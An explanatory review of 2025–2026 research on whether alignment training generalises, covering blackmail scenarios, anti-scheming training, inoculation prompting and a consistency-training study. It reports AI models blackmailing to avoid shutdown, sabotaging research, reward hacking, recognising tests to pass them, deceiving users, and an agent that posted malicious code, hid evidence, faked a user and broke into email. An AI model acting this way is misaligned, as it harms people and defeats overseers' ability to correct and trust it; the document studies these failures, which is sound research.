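In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a little training on good conduct would carry over to unrelated situations. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they built realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. For example, the model might have to admit uncertainty about a scientific conclusion instead of overstating it. These conversations made up a small share of an otherwise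 ordinary reinforcement learning run. The resulting model did better than a baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations of deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other behaviour.

The baseline began from the same starting point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. To see why that matters, suppose that an old model is honest in 70% of test cases and a new one, with more reinforcement learning and some new data about honesty, in 90%. If a third model, with the extra reinforcement learning but none of the new data, scores 85%, then the data added only 5 of the 20 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues made the same kind of comparison as that between the new model and the third, so a larger base model or more compute cannot explain their result. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether the training would work better or worse on a larger model.

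The improvement also spread between subjects. A model trained in good conduct only through conversations about health improved on tests of reward hacking and deception unrelated to health. A model trained without the health and science conversations still improved on health evaluations graded against physicians' criteria. These results are relevant to the part of the gap that concerns new situations.

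The 44 wins in 53 comparisons are weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent. Independent coin tosses would produce 44 or more wins less than once in a million tries, but many of the evaluations measure related things and all of them compare the same models, so a general shift towards caution could raise dozens of scores together. A count of wins also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. Reward-seeking casts doubt on these results for the usual reason, which is that a model that has learned what honesty graders reward could score well on many such tests. That is less likely here because the evaluations used different graders from the training, but it remains possible.

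Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on it than on the baseline, while prompts that asked for helpful health advice improved both models about equally. When they fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, misconduct spread to other subjects far less than it did in a comparison model. But this comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

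OpenAI's released models have improved on the same traits, first from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025), then to GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). The first improvement may have come without a larger base model, since o3 and the first GPT-5 models reportedly use the same one.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic's main example is blackmail. In earlier fictional scenarios, the company had found that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Claude 4 and tested remedies.

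They concluded that the rewards had probably not encouraged blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the scenarios gave the model tools and left it to act by itself. Without relevant training, the model apparently treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which was one sign of this.

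The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the model behaves well. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
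| Same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Changing the content of the data reduced misconduct much more than increasing its quantity. Nearly three times as much data cut misconduct from about 3% to about 1%, while adding the reasons, with the amount of data roughly constant, cut it from 15% to about 3%. The advice data matched the largest collection with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though it contained only conversations in which the user, not the model, had to decide what to do.

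Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues had a model draft each answer, compare it with Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), and rewrite it. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%. Sonnet 4 itself wrote and revised this data, so the improvement did not require a stronger teacher. A much weaker model might not have revised its own answers as well, so capability may have helped indirectly.

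A second approach changed how the model predicted AI characters would behave. The researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were written to resemble the blackmail test. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

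These methods all address a gap in what training covered. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that they would stop a model from learning exploits that its rewards favour. Developers still need better reward design for that. The researchers also lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale, because most of their experiments used Anthropic's mid-sized and small models.

### Does alignment training generalise?

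Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. At first sight, this contradicts *Teaching Claude Why*.

Much of the conflict disappears because Kutasov and colleagues had found the same problem with the obvious remedy. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

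Sonnet 4.5's test scores were misleading in another way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's measured rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Training on scenarios that resemble the tests may have helped the model recognise them, though nobody seems to have checked.

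Anthropic has applied the newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and reports excellent results on a blackmail test. Yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since been involved in cyber exploits against real people and systems, and in attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that good conduct in ethical dilemmas carries over to other dilemmas but less well to long technical tasks, where a model may not recognise that it faces an ethical choice and where other training has rewarded it for finishing.

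### Training against covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research to reduce covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short list of principles before acting, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. Other researchers then built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks.

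| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, unfamiliar environments | 13% | 0.4% | about 33-fold |
| o4-mini, unfamiliar environments | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

The last row covers deception, such as a model claiming to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the sizes of the reductions are not directly comparable. Nearly half of the deception remained in the test closest to ordinary use.

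The training may also have made models better at recognising evaluations. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

Inoculation prompting works in almost the opposite way. In the training prompt, developers tell the model that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or even ask for it, and they remove that instruction before people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in the Anthropic study of reward hacking described earlier. Models with permission to cheat still learned to cheat on the training tasks, but learning to cheat mostly no longer led to other misconduct.

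A simple model of imitation suggests why this might work. If a language model gives an example probability $p$, training on that example raises its score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. Suppose a cheating answer has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% under a prompt that asks for cheating. The increase is then proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, because the second prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour and leaves the language model less to learn.

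The same reasoning favours putting a bad instruction before a good answer, because the instruction makes the answer less likely, so training pushes the model towards it more strongly. Kutasov and colleagues report that misconduct fell further when they trained the model to give exemplary answers after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. In reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues used, another plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat has less reason to classify its own behaviour as wrongdoing. In either case, the model can still exploit the faulty tests.

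### A training effect that reversed with size

None of these studies varied model size systematically. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with models of 70 billion. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, for example by having it write several answers, choosing one and training the model on that answer. It needs few or no human labels, so it is easy to scale.

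The researchers fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied consistency training and measured the change. These are the results for the five methods they tried at both sizes.

| Failure | Runs with less misconduct, 7–20B | Runs with less misconduct, 70B | Average change, 7–20B (points) | Average change, 70B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | −9.1 | +23.0 |
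| Broad misalignment | 61% | 100% | −1.8 | −22.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern | 46% | 90% | −0.3 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | +4.2 | +8.2 |

Training that had usually reduced reward hacking in the smaller models increased it in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit tests more coherently. Learning to be consistent may remove a habit that a small model shows only occasionally, but entrench a strategy that is already stable.

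The result is weak evidence that scale makes reward hacking harder to remove, because the sample is so small. The ten runs applied five methods once each to two closely related Llama models, so they are far from ten independent tests. The larger models also trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with 3 for reward hacking in the smaller ones, and longer training alone could strengthen whatever a model already does. Two of the other failures improved much more at the larger size. The result is still a good reason to repeat safety tests at the size a developer plans to release.

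The study also casts some doubt on the idea that choosing the best answers makes training safe. In best-of-$n$ sampling,

$$P(\text{chosen answer is misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

where $\eta(s)$ is the share of answers with score $s$ that are misaligned and $S_{\max}$ is the highest of the $n$ scores. If half of all answers score high, and 60% of those are misaligned compared with 40% of the rest, a random answer is misaligned 50% of the time. The best of three is misaligned 57.5% of the time, because at least one of the three scores high in seven cases out of eight. If the percentages were the other way round, selection would lower the rate to 42.5%.

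$\eta$ usually varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores, too little to explain the large changes. Training the smaller models on a single answer of their own, without selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. For sycophancy, selection or revision seemed to matter more. Training on single answers left sycophancy almost unchanged on average, while four of the five consistency methods raised it by 4 to 8 points.

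Using answers from a stronger model did not help either. When Africa and Mani replaced half of an 8-billion-parameter model's training answers with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, most of the reduction in reward hacking disappeared. Using answers from another 8-billion-parameter model made the reduction larger. They tested only one model and one kind of failure, but the result suggests that a more capable teacher does not always provide better training.

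Two other methods, tested only on the smaller models, cut reward hacking by about 50 points. They also left the models with average scores of 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may be unable to cheat, so this kind of improvement would be of little use to developers.

### Present evidence and forecasts

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, said at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and that the risks are meaningful even within 6 to 12 months. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

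Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent working on an assigned challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into a maintainer's email. The incident shows that a recent model can go to great lengths to complete a task, but one case isn't enough to tell how common such behaviour is. It is also unclear whether the agent was pursuing a grader's approval or the assigned goal.

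Optimists and pessimists agree about more of the present evidence than their conclusions suggest. evhub, for example, is positive about current models but still very worried about future ones. The improvement on blackmail tests and the GitHub incident can both be real. By measuring existing models, researchers could answer the open questions about how often they misbehave in ordinary work, how much of their good behaviour depends on recognising a test, and how far alignment training carries over to technical tasks.

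The larger disagreement is whether methods that work now will keep working on models whose output people cannot check. Transformer quotes the view that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman. OpenAI expects that scheming will not diminish with scale, since a stronger model should be better at it. Kutasov and colleagues are encouraged that their methods may continue to work for future Claude models, but they also call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. These are all forecasts, as is Christiano's three-year period. No experiment described here supports a particular date or shows that the present remedies would work on much more capable systems.

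Greater capability may also make this kind of evidence harder to collect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Apollo Research relied on written reasoning to discover that o3 and o4-mini behaved better when they thought about being evaluated. The same experiment could miss the effect in a model that does not write out such thoughts.
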